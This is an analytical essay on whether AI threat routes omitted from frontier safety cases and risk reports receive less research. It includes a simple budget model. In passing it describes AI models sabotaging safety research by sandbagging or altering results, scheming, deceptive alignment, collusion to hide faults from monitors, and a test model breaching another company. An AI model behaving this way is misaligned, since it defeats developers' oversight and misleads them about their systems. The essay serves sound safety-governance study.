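# Do AI threat routes left out of safety cases receive less research?

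## What safety cases are and how a threat route comes to be left out

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Usually the developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator relies on it to decide whether the system may go into service. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire, and offshore oil and gas producers followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and to the possibility that such a system contributes to a catastrophe.

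A threat route is a sequence of events by which an AI system could contribute to catastrophe. There are too many to examine in one document, so a safety case lists some and leaves out the rest. A study of a listed route can strengthen an argument that somebody has to write or approve. The study's credit is how much it strengthens that argument, and a study of an unlisted route gets little or none. If companies, government institutes and funders favor work that gets credit, unlisted routes could lose money, evaluations and attention. But the lists may only reflect what researchers were already studying, in which case routes are left out because they were neglected, and leaving them out doesn't cause the neglect.

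### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The developer has to explain why the evidence implies that the objective has been met, so evidence alone or a checklist of good practices is not enough. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

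A short example comes from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), whose *Safety case template for frontier AI* deals with cyberattacks. Simplified, one branch of it runs like this:

- Top claim: the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.
- Sub-claim: the system does not enable a technically minded non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
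- More specific sub-claim: on a set of practice tasks that stand in for this skill, the system scores no higher than an apprentice.
- Evidence: the test results, together with reasons to think that the tasks are a fair stand-in and that the testers got the best out of the system.

A threat route is left out when the top claim is split into sub-claims. Splitting "no unacceptable cyber risk" into particular scenarios works only if the scenarios cover everything that matters, and Goemans and colleagues include that assumption as a separate claim in the argument. They defend a short list by choosing the easiest attacks, since a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. For wholly new kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the case if something turns up, rather than listing scenarios. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins,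 Habli and Morgan (2026), who come to the subject from traditional safety engineering, object that this part of the template goes from claim to evidence without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

One level up, the template sets cyber risk beside other domains, such as loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Goemans and colleagues add a claim there that this breakdown is adequate, in that developers have identified all the major domains and the individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. This is a residual claim, or a claim that everything outside the listed routes adds little risk. They place it outside the scope of their template and expect developers to support it with external assessments or standard hazard analyses. That scope is reasonable for a paper about cyberattacks, but it leaves the template least developed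 on the claim that is meant to cover every unlisted domain.

### The formats, from 2024 to 2026

A safety-case format is any template, sketch or recurring report structure that determines which claims and threat routes a safety argument covers. Formats matter more here than any single case because later writers copy them.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024), the earliest influential account of AI safety cases, sorts the possible arguments for a system's safety into four types. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument holds that the restrictions around the system would prevent it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system would not cause one even if it could. A deference argument relies on assurances from AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect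 developers to move through the types in that order as systems grow more capable.

These are types of reassurance, and they don't specify any dangers. Developers identify dangers through a separate six-step procedure. They first describe what they want to deploy, then translate "no catastrophe" into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers. Next they justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the deployment into subsystems, and ask what each subsystem could do alone and then what they could do in combination. The framework of Clymer and colleagues therefore leaves the list of threat routes open, and whoever completes the second step decides what is on it.

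Buhl and colleagues wrote a general guide later in 2024. Their worked sketch covers catastrophic harm from certain dangerous capabilities, a focus they took from safety policies AI companies had already published. The template by Goemans and colleagues, also from 2024, covers cyberattacks and uses only the inability argument.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, announced a programme in 2024 to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, concentrating on loss of control and autonomy. One sketch deals with control measures. Another, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), starts from a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. According to Feakins and colleagues, the institute's researchers built directly on the argument types of Clymer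 and colleagues, so much of this literature draws on the same source.

Company risk reports came next. In a risk report, a company publishes its assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. It has to state how large it thinks the risk is and why, which is less demanding than showing that the system is safe enough, as a full safety case must. Joshua Clymer, whose answers appear in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, prefers risk reports in the near term because they take less work and set less restrictive conditions for proceeding.

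The main series comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October as practice for what the company's own safety policy might later require. It covers misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend) that could lead to a later catastrophe. The first regular edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in February and also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. An August edition raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

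In practice, there is no sharp distinction between a risk report and a safety case. A summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes Anthropic's pilot report as the first safety case on misalignment from a leading AI company. The reports count among the formats because they share a structure. In each, Anthropic divides the misalignment risk into numbered "pathways" (nine in the pilot and eight in the February report), argues against each one, and then gives a verdict in words.

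Specialists in older fields of safety engineering see gaps that go beyond any single threat route. Habli and colleagues observe that work on frontier AI safety cases has dealt almost exclusively with large-scale risks from dangerous capabilities, and has yet to be connected to the more immediate harm that can result when a general-purpose model is used in a safety-critical product. Feakins and colleagues argue that the literature concentrates too much on the moment of release. In aviation or nuclear power, the safety argument is supposed to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. A threat route that starts during training, such as tampering with a model's data, fits awkwardly into an argument that begins once the model is finished.

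### Four kinds of omission

A route counts as omitted if it is not on the safety case's list of routes, even if the writers discuss it elsewhere in the document. A route can be omitted in four ways, and the incentives to research it differ between them.

Writers sometimes exclude a route openly by stating their scope. Anthropic (2025) limited the pilot to harm caused largely by a model's own actions and set aside threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central part. In the February report, Anthropic published its criteria for choosing threats. It looks for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies, and a scenario that holds up against historical precedent. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others. Anthropic keeps the list short because it expects concentrating on a few risks to produce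 stronger safeguards than covering many thinly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that cyber risk is still outside the core threats.

Research on a threat route outside a safety case's scope can earn no credit in the case, because no part of the argument could use it. But the exclusion is public, so funders looking for neglected problems can find candidates in the scope statement. Other teams at the same company may also be working on the topic already. Anthropic, for example, points to its own research on child safety, political bias and the labour market, none of which feeds into the verdicts on catastrophic risk. Of the ways a route can be left out, exclusion by scope is therefore the one under which research could most easily continue.

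A residual claim, by contrast, covers the unlisted routes without examining them. In its February report, Anthropic claims that its eight pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and that similar safeguards address, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". It does not claim that the list is complete. This kind of claim relies on the shared safeguards, so better monitoring strengthens the safety case for listed and unlisted routes alike. A study showing that an unlisted route gets past those safeguards would weaken the case, so a company has little reason to commission one while drafting its argument, though an outside reviewer has good reason to. Whether a residual claim reduces research on a route may therefore depend mostly on who funds the research.

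thezvi argues that defeating eight known routes is little evidence about unknown ones if the developer prepared for those eight in particular, just as a good exam mark shows general knowledge only if the pupil had not seen the questions. Anthropic would presumably reply that its main evidence, on the model's aims and abilities, is not specific to any route. That seems right for routes that need a consistently ill-intentioned model, but weaker for the others.

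In other cases the writers name a route, concede that it is a problem, and reach the same verdict as before. In February, Anthropic grants that it is hard to rule out hidden behaviours planted by adversaries in models that governments use, but still counts the model's lack of harmful tendencies as a strong mitigating factor on that pathway. thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes objections several times in the August edition without changing its conclusions. This need not be a mistake, because the verdicts are coarse and a real extra risk can be too small to move "very low" to "low". But if no likely finding about the route would change the verdict, research on it earns almost no credit, however prominently the route appears in the document. This kind of omission is also easy to miss, because anyone who searches the document for the topic will find it and may assume it is covered. A written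 concession is still useful, since reviewers can challenge it and researchers can cite it in grant applications.

The remaining possibility is that the safety case never mentions the route. The effect of this on research is the hardest to predict. Funding may still shift towards the listed routes, but if nobody thought to include a route, there may have been nobody studying it either, in which case leaving it out changed nothing. It is also hard for outsiders to prove that a route is absent, because Anthropic redacts parts of its reports, including a whole appendix in February, and different writers use different names for the same danger. Claims that a route is missing altogether therefore deserve more suspicion than claims about a scope statement anyone can read.

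### Five routes as test cases

Five routes make useful tests, because the formats treat them so differently.

Sabotage of safety research is the listed route. Companies use their own models in research meant to keep later models safe. A model could undermine that research by holding back effort or altering results, which would mislead its developers about the systems they build next. Anthropic has listed this route first among its pathways since the pilot, so it shows how much research a route gets when safety cases include it.

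Misalignment could also spread between copies of a model in use. A developer runs many copies at once, and one of them might, in unusual circumstances, adopt unintended aims and pass them on to the others. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer imagines a model that rarely turns hostile, but when it does, repeats the argument that convinced it to the other copies. The fault could be too rare to show up in testing but common enough to appear in use. Anthropic discusses such spread in the February report when it describes its safeguards, but does not give it a separate pathway.

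Harmful collusion among many AI systems is when several systems, perhaps from different developers, coordinate to cause harm that none of them would have caused alone. Unlike with spreading misalignment, the systems need not share aims or come to resemble each other. In the early formats, the closest match is the last step of the procedure by Clymer and colleagues, which considers subsystems in combination. But that step applies only to what one developer deploys, so it leaves out collusion between different companies' systems. Anthropic's February report covers a narrower version, in which models that grade or monitor another model help hide its faults.

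Somebody may also make a model misaligned on purpose. Anthropic's August definitions, as thezvi paraphrases them, distinguish misalignment that emerges naturally from misalignment that a person or an AI system has engineered, for instance by corrupting the training data. One form of engineered misalignment is a hidden loyalty, in which the model secretly favours a particular person, company or state while appearing to serve its users. Safety documents tend to separate misuse by people from misbehaviour by models, and this route involves both. It may be left out of a report on misuse because the model is the one that acts, and out of a report on misalignment because a person is to blame.

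The last of the five is gradual loss of human influence. People and institutions hand decisions to AI systems a little at a time, each step sensible enough, until humans can no longer steer the outcomes that matter to them. This route is very hard to fit into a safety case because no system has to break a rule or pursue a bad aim. Clymer and colleagues count a deployment as the cause of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems that belong to that deployment or originate from it. If a dozen companies each supply a share of the systems that take over human decisions, removing any one company would leave the result much the same. By this definition, no company's deployment is the cause, and each company could write a sound safety case for its own products. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in its risk reports by estimating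 what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices, but it does so only for the threats on its list.

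## The argument that omission takes research away

Leaving a route out of a safety case could cause displacement, a fall in research on that route because people or money moved to another. The argument that it does so has five steps:

1. A format lists some threat routes.
2. Staff have to produce evidence about the listed routes.
3. Research that supplies this evidence earns credit.
4. Hiring, computing time and evaluation contracts follow the credit.
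5. Unlisted routes lose people, so little evidence about them builds up, and the writers of the next safety case take the lack of evidence as grounds for leaving them out again.

Several sources support parts of this argument, but none makes all of it. Company documents show that listing threat routes creates work. Bowman describes research at Anthropic that became more valuable because a safety case needed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a demand for evidence can leave some risks unstudied, though it is about regulation. None of these sources shows managers moving people from an unlisted route to a listed one. The argument fails without that step, which is inferred from the incentives.

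### How a list creates work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two lists that require different amounts of work. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI maintains a threat model, sets capability thresholds, runs tests for every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards. The Research Categories include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI promises to study these further, but they have no thresholds of their own that could delay a release. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI describes threat models for every tracked category but not for the research ones. A team with a launch date will presumably start with the tests required for launch.

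Anthropic's list creates a different kind of work, because each pathway needs its own written argument. Bowman says that for the pilot report, the team defended a few dozen small claims and then wrote a couple of pages on each of the nine pathways. The work took about six months, and the team spent most of the later months asking people across the company who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. A route can also take up more than one place on the list. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the eight pathways in the August 2026 edition, three of which concern sabotage of research and development.

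Bowman also gives the clearest example of credit. Writing the pilot showed the team that an interpretability method (a way of examining a model's internal workings) could make part of the safety case much stronger, although Anthropic had not been prioritising it. The team also found that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three pathways. Bowman counts these findings as a benefit of the exercise, probably rightly, and recommends the exercise to other developers as a source of plans for future safeguards. But this also means that a project can gain priority because a listed pathway needs it, and Bowman doesn't say whether any other work lost priority.

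The team kept revising its nine pathways until it felt reasonably confident that ruling them out would rule out sabotage more broadly. These revisions improved the list, but they also give staff a reason to regard the unlisted routes as dealt with.

### From credit to budgets

Anthropic hoped that earlier versions of its safety policy would be an "internal forcing function" for work on important safeguards, according to its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A policy that sets required safeguards differs from a report that lists threat routes, but staff can learn from either one what the company has to be able to show. If such documents steer work as intended, they steer it towards the safeguards or threat routes they name.

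Companies can also get credit under the law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies following the Code are expected to look for a wide range of risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and to give particular attention to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

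Harmful manipulation is on neither list in the Preparedness Framework, but it is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the European Code and a Californian law. So a legal list brought this route into the company's risk assessment. The change has been modest so far, and manipulation does not yet have a developed set of tests. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It also thinks that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

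Contracts show more directly where money goes. The European Commission's AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for risk modelling and evaluations, divided largely by named risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The amounts in *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* come to €6.8 million for the four risks that the Code singles out and €1.2 million for broader "sociotechnical" risks. The research organisation FAR.AI won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, which are much the same materials that a company needs for a safety case.

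The contracts closely match the list, but this is weak evidence that the list caused them. Both serve the same law, and a shared view of which risks are serious could have shaped both. The tender also does not show that research on any other route lost funding.

In general, companies do seem to respond to incentives when choosing research topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial advice.

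Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial incentives. Their data end seven months before Anthropic published its pilot report, so safety cases can explain little of it. Company incentives also don't easily explain why only 6% of papers from universities, which never have to write safety cases, dealt with the same matters. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers lack data on how people use deployed systems, which may be part of the reason.

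### How thin evidence keeps a route off the list

In the last step of the argument, a temporary loss of research becomes a lasting one. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations. Mature evaluations usually take years of research, so a route that few people have studied will tend to fail the testing criterion whether or not it is dangerous.

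Something like this happened in the 2025 revision, when OpenAI split its model autonomy category into three. Self-improvement became a tracked category, while acting independently over long periods and self-replication became research categories. OpenAI placed these two lower because it judged that their threat models were not yet mature enough.

The same revision also contains a counterexample to the full cycle. For every research category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, invest in better measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible. An internal safety group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI therefore treats thin evidence as a reason to do more research on these capabilities as well as a reason not to track them. OpenAI's promise to do this research cannot delay a release, so busy staff may put other work first, but it still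 gives the research some support.

There is no such promise for routes on neither list. Gradual loss of human influence would have trouble meeting the measurability criterion, because no test of a single model before release could track it closely.

Casper and colleagues explain why this kind of difficulty biases a whole field. Researchers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, but the model can still express subtler biases through its choice of words and associations. These biases are harder to measure and so easier to neglect. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) guide much of AI research, and they cite a study which found that many benchmarks intended to measure harmlessness mainly reflected a model's general ability. Research guided by such scores would miss some dangers and measure others badly.

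Their main argument is about governments that wait for strong evidence before they regulate. If the postponed regulation would have forced companies to disclose information, waiting makes the evidence harder to get. The last step of the displacement argument is circular in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a government may need new powers to get a company's internal information, whereas the company's own researchers already have access to it. They may instead lack time and a reason to look.

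Leaving a route out currently takes little justification. Anthropic must state its general criteria but need not give a reason for each threat it rejects. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* proposes that future reports include a section on "Risks Not Considered", covering every risk that another major company lists, some in only a sentence or two.

Complaints about particular gaps are common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' safety frameworks concentrate on some kinds of risk and put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen objects that risk reports neglect misalignment that spreads during use. These complaints establish that frameworks and risk reports leave things out, which nobody disputes, but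 they don't measure how much research is lost as a result.

### Greenblatt's objection

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raises a different worry, that writing a safety case puts researchers in the frame of arguing that a model is safe. He expects this to make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk, although he adds that companies might suppress such evidence whether they write safety cases or risk reports. He thinks the problem is worse because a company that failed to produce a good safety case very likely wouldn't stop, and would press its staff to make the company look as good as possible.

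Greenblatt prefers a risk report that gathers the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Outside experts without a financial stake would review the report. He accepts that a developer might still write a safety case, provided the report includes both the case and criticism of it.

Greenblatt also considers the best reply to his position, which is that developers should carry the burden of proof. On this view, "the companies can't show that this is safe" is a better starting point for politics than "there is no compelling evidence of risk", especially when the companies control the evidence. He agrees about the burden of proof, but he doubts that failure to meet it would move anyone to act, and he expects a focus on safety cases to usually produce bad ones.

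Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt has rediscovered a familiar failure called "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. They say a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so developers don't have to choose between writing one and looking for danger. This is a good account of what a safety case should be, but it doesn't settle what a company under commercial pressure will produce, which is what Greenblatt's prediction is about. Neither side offers data from inside AI companies.

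The closest thing to such data is an admission by Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one reason the company gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that the old version created perverse incentives. Declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The admission concerns thresholds, and it doesn't show that anyone acted on the incentive. Still, it supports Greenblatt's general point that an unwelcome finding can create burdens for the people who have to report it.

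Greenblatt's objection is relevant to omission, though he does not say that money moves from unlisted routes to listed ones. If a safety case gives credit only for reassuring results, it does not reward the search for danger even on a listed route. The incentive is worse on an unlisted route, since an alarming result would undermine the residual claim. Calling the document a risk report may not remove the problem. Bowman describes Anthropic's pilot risk report as a document on why the company thinks the risk is very low.

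### One lab's research budget

A small model shows when credit could shift research from one route to another, and by how much. A lab has N researcher-months to divide between a listed route and an unlisted one. It values x months of research on a route at (r + λc) ln x, where r is how much the research reduces risk, c is how much credit it earns and λ is the weight the lab puts on credit. The logarithm means that each extra month on a route adds less value than the month before. The lab chooses the split that maximizes the total value of both routes.

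At the best split, moving a little time from one route to the other gains nothing, so (r + λc)/x must be equal for both routes. Each route therefore receives months in proportion to its r + λc. Suppose research on both routes reduces risk equally well (r = 1), and the listed route earns full credit (c = 1) and the unlisted route none (c = 0). The unlisted route then gets N/(2 + λ) months. With N = 100, it gets 50 months if the lab ignores credit (λ = 0) and 33.3 if the lab weighs credit as heavily as risk reduction (λ = 1).

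| Weight on credit (λ) | Credit for unlisted route (c) | Total months (N) | Listed route | Unlisted route | Unlisted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 42.9% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |

The third row matters most for the argument. If the need to write safety cases leads the lab to expand its safety staff time from 100 months to 150, the unlisted route is back at 50 months. Its share has fallen from a half to a third only because all of the added time went to the listed route. A falling share of research therefore need not mean a falling amount, and a count of papers or grants that reports only percentages cannot establish displacement.

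Someone could object that an even split of 150 months would have given the unlisted route 75, so it has still lost 25. That comparison is right if the lab would have grown anyway. If the lab grew only because it had to write safety cases, the extra 50 months would not otherwise have existed, and the unlisted route gets no less research than before.

The last two rows vary the credit for the unlisted route. Better monitoring might help with both routes. Research prompted by the unlisted one would then get half credit, and the loss would shrink to about seven months. Or the lab might expect such research to weaken its safety case, as Greenblatt's objection suggests. The credit would then be negative, and at −0.5 the unlisted route would keep only 20 months.

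The loss grows quickly as the split becomes more uneven. Dividing 100 months into 66.7 and 33.3 reduces risk by as much as an even split of about 94 months would, so it wastes the equivalent of about six months. An 80/20 split wastes 20. In this model, a mild preference for work that earns credit wastes little effort, but a reluctance to find bad news can waste much more.

These figures illustrate the logic and don't estimate any real lab's behaviour. They depend heavily on the assumption of equal r. If the listed route is more dangerous or easier to make progress on, it should get more of the budget, and some of the shift is good judgement. The logarithm also matters, because it makes the first few days on a route so valuable that the lab never abandons one completely. But real research often needs a minimum team, and a lab might close a small project rather than shrink it.

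### What the argument needs

The argument works only if credit matters, which in the model means that λ is well above zero. Legal presumptions and tests that can delay a release both raise λ. Some critics think safety cases carry too little weight for credit to matter much, and if they are right, the lab's split of research will hardly change.

The argument also requires the budget to grow too slowly to make up for the shift. In the model, the unlisted route keeps its original 50 months if the total grows by λ/2, or 50% when λ = 1. Money from a new evaluation tender counts towards this growth. But the model's budget is researchers' time, which may be harder to expand than spending. The pilot report took six months, even though Bowman says Anthropic could already draw on several teams' worth of work on misalignment safety cases. If the same specialists write the reports and would otherwise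 study unlisted routes, new money won't replace their time until the company can hire and train others.

Finally, the argument requires that no other funder fills the gap. A university, charity or government could restore the unlisted route to 50 months by spending 16.7 months of effort on it, as long as the lab kept its own 33.3. But a lab that knew about the outside work might cut back. If it treats outside research as a full substitute for its own, restoring the route to 50 takes 50 months of outside effort, and the lab then spends all of its own 100 on the listed route. To fill the gap, the outside funder also has to choose its topics independently. The European tender went beyond the Code's four named risks, but it put more than five times as much money into those four as into the sociotechnical risks outside them.

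## The argument that safety-case formats follow existing research

Safety cases may omit some threat routes because little research exists on them, whereas the displacement argument holds that the omission reduces the research. People who write safety cases can cite only existing evidence, so they include a route if somebody has already worked out a threat model, built an evaluation and learned to interpret the results, and leave it out if none of this has been done. On this view, the neglect would be just as bad if nobody had ever used safety cases for AI.

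If that is right, adding a route to a format does little good by itself. A company that had to cover gradual loss of human influence by next month would probably produce a few pages of speculation, because it has no good test to run. Money for basic research would help more, and the route would enter the formats once companies had something to say about it. Under this view, research on a route would also pick up before the route appeared in a format.

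### What the writers of formats had to work with

Goemans and colleagues say they wrote their template on cyberattacks because the near-term risk was relatively well established and researchers had a fairly developed understanding of how such attacks happen. They chose the inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers already relied on it, often without stating it. Their template makes the argument explicit. For the attack scenarios they relied mainly on other researchers' earlier risk modelling, and for the test tasks they point to an existing benchmark.

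The gaps in the template also reflect what researchers knew at the time. It covers people who use AI to attack more effectively, but leaves AI systems that attack on their own to future research, because that ability still looked speculative in 2024. A template based on current knowledge can go out of date quickly. Within two years, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

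The pattern extends beyond one template. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that the people who build scenarios and the people who estimate probabilities often work separately, so the estimates depend on "data availability rather than causal relevance". Even in cybersecurity, which has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, scenarios are only partly covered. Loss of control has no comparable catalogue and no historical cases. This supports the view that formats follow research, but it is not reassuring, because researchers may have studied the threats with the most data rather than the most dangerous ones.

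Some sketches start from an existing research method rather than a danger. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* examines what assurance a training method proposed in 2018 could give and what is still missing. Because the method suits situations in which a few bad outputs can do little damage, the sketch is set inside one company, with an AI research assistant and a more autonomous copy of it confined to an offline data centre. This setting excludes collusion between different companies' systems, however dangerous that might be.

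In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team describes the problems listed in its debate sketch as "not novel to the safety case sketch", which serves to define them more precisely. One of them, that a debater can win with a false argument too complex to refute, was already in the literature by 2020. The team chose honesty as its first target partly because of the state of research. Honesty is easier to define than other aspects of alignment, can sometimes be checked, and is already roughly the aim of several other research programmes. The team also cites danger, since many routes to large-scale harm from misaligned systems involve deception.

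The team's statement is good evidence of where the sketch's contents came from. It is weaker evidence of why other routes were left out, because it concerns problems within a route the team had already decided to study. The omitted routes could have been unstudied, or studied and passed over.

Feakins and colleagues are a useful comparison because they set out to rethink how the field writes safety cases. Their worked example argues that a frontier system will not have a catastrophic impact. It examines two of what they say are many hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while concealing other aims. For evidence they cite twelve existing publications, on topics such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. One is the debate sketch, whose authors don't think it can yet support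 a strong argument.

So even critics of the field began with its familiar hazards and existing studies. But they wanted to demonstrate a method of argument, which did not require looking for new dangers. A company with a duty to find every serious hazard might search more widely.

### A gap that missing evidence does not explain

Google DeepMind's safety framework is harder to reconcile with this view. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. They note that DeepMind's broader framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. In other research, DeepMind has also identified mistakes and the structural risks of many interacting AI agents, but the framework covers neither. It also omits combinations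 of misuse and misalignment, which would include a model that someone has deliberately made misaligned.

DeepMind's researchers therefore knew of at least two routes that its framework leaves out. Someone who thinks formats follow research can answer that naming a danger is much easier than studying it. That answer is reasonable for interacting agents but weak for mistakes, because engineers have plenty of evidence about how one bad change gets past ordinary controls. Barrett and colleagues cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and an erroneous 2012 software deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

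DeepMind may have had a good reason to leave mistakes out, such as a belief that its normal engineering practices deal with them, but a general lack of evidence can't be the reason. Safety-case formats seem to follow the research that AI safety specialists already read and cite, rather than all existing research. Mature work from other fields can go unused, so a wider search for evidence might fill some gaps without new research.

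### Causes of neglect that need no format

A threat route can be so hard to study that researchers avoid it and writers of safety cases can't make an argument about it. The route would then be left out of safety cases and receive less research, but neither would cause the other.

Some threat routes are hard to define. "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" calls scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, "hard to conceptualise and formalise", and replaces it with the narrower problem of showing that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards during training. That is a sensible way to make progress, but any part of scheming that the narrower problem misses may go unstudied. Gradual loss of human influence is probably even harder to define, because researchers would first need to agree on how much influence people should keep, and over what.

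Other threat routes are hard to test on current models. UK AISI points out that experiments on alignment methods usually have to use current models to provide evidence about future ones. Spreading misalignment is especially hard to test for because the first fault may be very rare. Deliberately engineered misalignment is easier to test, because one team can train a hidden aim into a model and another can try to remove it without knowing what the first team did. UK AISI proposes experiments of this kind. If engineered misalignment still turns out to be neglected, difficulty of testing is a poor explanation.

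Some routes are also largely outside a company's control. No developer can inspect its competitors' systems or change how they interact with its own, so a safety team would struggle to study collusion between companies' models or act on its findings. Governments could do more, but Goemans and colleagues note that national security concerns can keep attack methods secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to build threat models.

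Academic incentives may also matter. UK AISI argues that researchers struggle to tell which alignment problems are most critical, so they concentrate on those that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable. Journals and conferences presumably reward similar qualities. A vague problem with no clean experiment is risky for someone who needs publications, whether or not any company lists it. This would help explain why Strauss and colleagues found so few university papers on high-stakes issues in deployed AI.

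These difficulties explain well why the routes were neglected at first, but they explain less of what happens afterwards. If only a handful of people work on a difficult route, it could be especially likely to lose them when a company needs specialists for its next risk report.

### How a record can harden

The main reply accepts most of this view but adds that a format can begin as a record of what researchers know and later influence what they study, once other people reuse it. Evidence that formats follow research therefore doesn't refute the displacement argument.

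The one-lab model from the previous section can illustrate this if its 100 researcher-months are a yearly budget. One route is on the list because it has already received 100 months of research, and the other has received none. Suppose a route joins the list once it reaches 100 months. If the lab ignores credit, the unlisted route gets 50 months a year and joins after two years. If the lab weighs credit as heavily as risk reduction, the route gets 33.3 months a year and joins after three years. The list accurately recorded existing research at the start, but it then delayed the second route's listing by a year.

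The delay becomes permanent if reviewers compare the unlisted route with the listed one and accept it only when it has, say, three-quarters as much research behind it. Without credit, the unlisted route reaches that threshold in six years, with 300 months of research to the listed route's 400. With credit, it gains only half as many months each year as the listed route, so it never reaches even half the listed route's total. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether "mature enough" means good enough to support an argument or as good as the evidence on the routes already listed.

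*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building safety cases from modules that writers reuse from one system to the next, changing only the claims and evidence. This saves a lot of work on threat routes that already have a module, but for other routes someone has to design one from scratch. The paper describes its broader patterns as adaptable rather than fixed, so if they did become fixed, it would be a side effect of writers reusing them for convenience.

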